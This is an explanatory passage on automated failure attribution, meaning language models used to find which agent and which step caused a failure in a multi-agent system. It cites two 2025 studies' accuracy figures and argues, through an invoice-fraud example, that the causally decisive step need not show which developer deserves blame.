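Tracing a failure gets harder when several agents share the work. Suppose one agent reads the wholesaler's invoices, a second compares them with past orders and a third pays. After the fraud, somebody has to go through a log that may run to thousands of lines. Researchers have tried using language models to do this, which they call automated failure attribution.

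Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best accuracy any method reached was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the exact step. Showing a model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while having it go through the log one step at a time worked better for finding the step.

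Later that year, *Abduct, Act, Predict* reported much better results on the same logs by having the model work out what would have happened if each suspect step had gone differently. The method found the right step 47% of the time in automatically generated systems and 29% of the time in more complex, hand-built ones. Today's models are considerably stronger than those tested, so the current figures may be much higher. At the 2025 level of accuracy, the methods could help an engineer decide where to look first, but a court should not have relied on them to choose a defendant.

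Even if this method were more accurate, it would not show who deserves blame, because its definition of a decisive step is purely causal. In the wholesaler's case, the reading agent accepted the false account number and the checking agent let it through. Correcting either mistake would have saved the £18,000, and the reading agent's mistake counts as the decisive step because it came first. But the wholesaler may have bought the checking agent to catch mistakes like this one, which an investigator would learn from the contract and the product's description, not from the log. If so, the checking agent's developer deserves more blame than the reading agent's developer.
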